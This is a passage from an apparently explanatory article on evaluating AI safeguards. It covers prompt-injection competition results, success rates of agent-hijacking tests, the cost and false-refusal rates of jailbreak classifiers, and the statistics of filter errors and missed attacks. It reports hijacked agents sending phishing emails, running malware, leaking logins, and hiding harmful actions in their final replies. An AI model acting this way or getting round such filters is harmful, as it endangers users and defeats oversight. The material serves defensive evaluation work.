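The rerun of successful attacks may be more useful to testers. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of them on all the models. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks people wrote against weak ones will therefore get reassuring results whether or not the model is secure.

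*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The average success rate was 27.1 percent for indirect injections, 5.7 percent for direct attacks, and 12.7 percent overall. But there were 62,000 successes, or 3.4 percent of all attempts, so these averages must use a different denominator or weighting. They are therefore a poor baseline for judging whether agents had become safer by 2026.

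### A government test of agent hijacking

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the 2026 competition. About a year earlier, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it published its own test of indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted older attacks fairly well. New attacks from a joint exercise with the UK's institute raised the measured success rate from 11 to 81 percent, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers.

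NIST, the center's parent organization, also recommends looking at the results for each task as well as the average. An average of 50 percent could mean that attackers can always make an agent send a harmless message but never make it run malicious code, or the reverse. In later tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which also says that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading US ones.

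### What a filter costs

A filter that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations should also report how much a filter hinders honest users. Some of the best public figures are for filters that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks, mainly requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the original version of its filters on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refused conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

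Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an updated version of that system with three successors. People tried to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the answer of a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions:

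| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production version starts with a very small filter that monitors the protected model's internal activity as the model writes. This filter sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger filter. Anthropic measured the refusals in the last row on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The test ran in shadow mode, which normally means a filter records its decisions without enforcing them.

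By the test's standard, a model without safeguards succeeds on all eight questions. With the production version, no jailbreak succeeded on all eight in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. This version clearly saves a lot of computing, but its security gain over the older systems is less certain. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the separate filters, there would be about a 12 percent chance that testers would find at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the paid program did find jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the system with a low-compute filter and a larger one, though this took automated tools and a lot of effort.

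Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025. The 0.073 percent in their own table is a better baseline, since it comes from the system they rebuilt and attacked. Against that baseline, the refusal rate fell by about a third, though it was slightly higher than that of either intermediate system.

Filters can also delay replies, and an average can obscure the longest waits. Suppose the larger filter takes one second and checks 5.5 percent of requests. The average delay is only 0.055 seconds, but about one request in 18 is delayed by the full second. Testers should therefore also report the delay for the slowest requests. Filters that check a reply while the model is writing it can avoid some of this delay.

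A system can also hand a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5 did this, and The Decoder reports that more than 95 percent of sessions were unaffected. In the rest, up to one session in 20, users may have received a weaker answer than expected, and a count of refusals would not include these sessions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wide safety margin and that its filters will continue to block some harmless uses.

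### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a filter with low error rates can be wrong about most of the requests it blocks, because attacks are rare. Suppose that a million requests include 100 attacks, and that a filter catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of honest requests:

| | Attacks | Honest requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Let through | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
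| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 blocked requests are attacks, or 1.9 percent. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the filter's true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are attacks} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times \pi}{\text{TPR} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)}.$$

On a benchmark where half of the requests are attacks, 99.5 percent of the requests the same filter blocks would be attacks. In the earlier example, cutting false blocks to 0.05 percent of honest requests would raise the share of blocked requests that are attacks to only 16 percent.

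An operator who closed an account after one block would therefore close accounts over about 53 honest requests for every attack. It is better to use an uncertain alarm to trigger another check. Suppose a first filter that needs little compute forwards 99 of the 100 attacks and 5 percent of the honest requests, about 50,000, to the filter from the example. If the two filters' errors are independent, together they catch 94 attacks and falsely block 250 honest requests. The share of blocks that are attacks rises to 27 percent, but one more attack is missed. In practice, both filters often flag the same harmless questions, so the improvement would be smaller.

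Repeated use also raises an honest user's chance of being blocked. If false blocks are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 99 percent chance of at least one when the false-block rate is 0.5 percent, and a 39 percent chance when it is 0.05 percent. False blocks probably aren't independent, because some people's work resembles an attack more than others'. Cunningham and colleagues found that their small filter flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger filters did. A low average rate over all traffic could therefore hide a serious obstacle for biologists.

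### Attacks that nobody notices

An operator can have people read the 5,095 blocked requests and find the 95 attacks, but the attack success rate in use also depends on how many attacks got through. The filter missed 5 attacks if it catches 95 percent of them, and 95 if it catches half. The blocked requests could look the same in both cases, so reading them does not reveal how many attacks the filter missed.

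Reading a random sample of the other requests is hardly practical. With 5 attacks among 994,905 requests, reviewers would have to read about 450,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and they might not recognize it.

Operators can plant known attacks in their own traffic and count how many the filter catches, but this measures the catch rate only for the kinds of attack they thought to plant. They can also estimate the total number of attacks by comparing two filters. Suppose one catches 60 attacks, the other catches 40, and 30 of these are the same. The first filter caught three quarters of the attacks that the second one caught, which suggests a total of 60/0.75, or 80. This assumes that the filters miss attacks independently. If attacks that evade one filter tend to evade the other, the true total is higher.

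A developer's test results are likewise not enough to forecast harm. Estimating the number of successful attacks from a success rate of, say, 3 percent per attempt would also require knowing how many attempts real attackers make and how closely those attempts resemble the ones in the test.

Users' complaints cannot supply the missing data either, because an agent's reply can hide a harmful action from the user. In the competition, the judge found that the final reply hid about half of the harmful actions taken by agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The record of an agent's tool calls contains the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.
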